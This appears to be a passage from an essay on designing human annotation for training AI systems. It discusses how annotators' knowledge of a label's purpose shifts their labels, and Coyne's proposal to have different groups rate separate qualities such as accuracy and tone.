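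Annotators can infer from a question's wording whether they are judging an output or making a decision about the system. Coyne contrasts asking whether an output is offensive with asking whether it is offensive enough that the system shouldn't be able to produce it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their labels when they believed the labels would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Telling annotators what their labels are for can therefore change the labels, so a team should treat this information as part of the format.

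Coyne recommends having annotators rate each quality separately, in whatever role suits it. Experts could judge factual accuracy, designers could decide on tone, and a representative group could decide how the system handles political controversies. This would remove some of the conflict between formats, because nobody would have to weigh accuracy against detail while judging either one. Developers would still need to combine the results, and Coyne accepts that someone has to decide how much each quality counts. For medical advice, evidence about which answers lead to fewer dosing mistakes could help settle the trade-off. For an essay on the French Revolution, no comparable outcome shows how much detail a reader should give up for accuracy, so developers have to decide whether to set that weight themselves or let readers set it.
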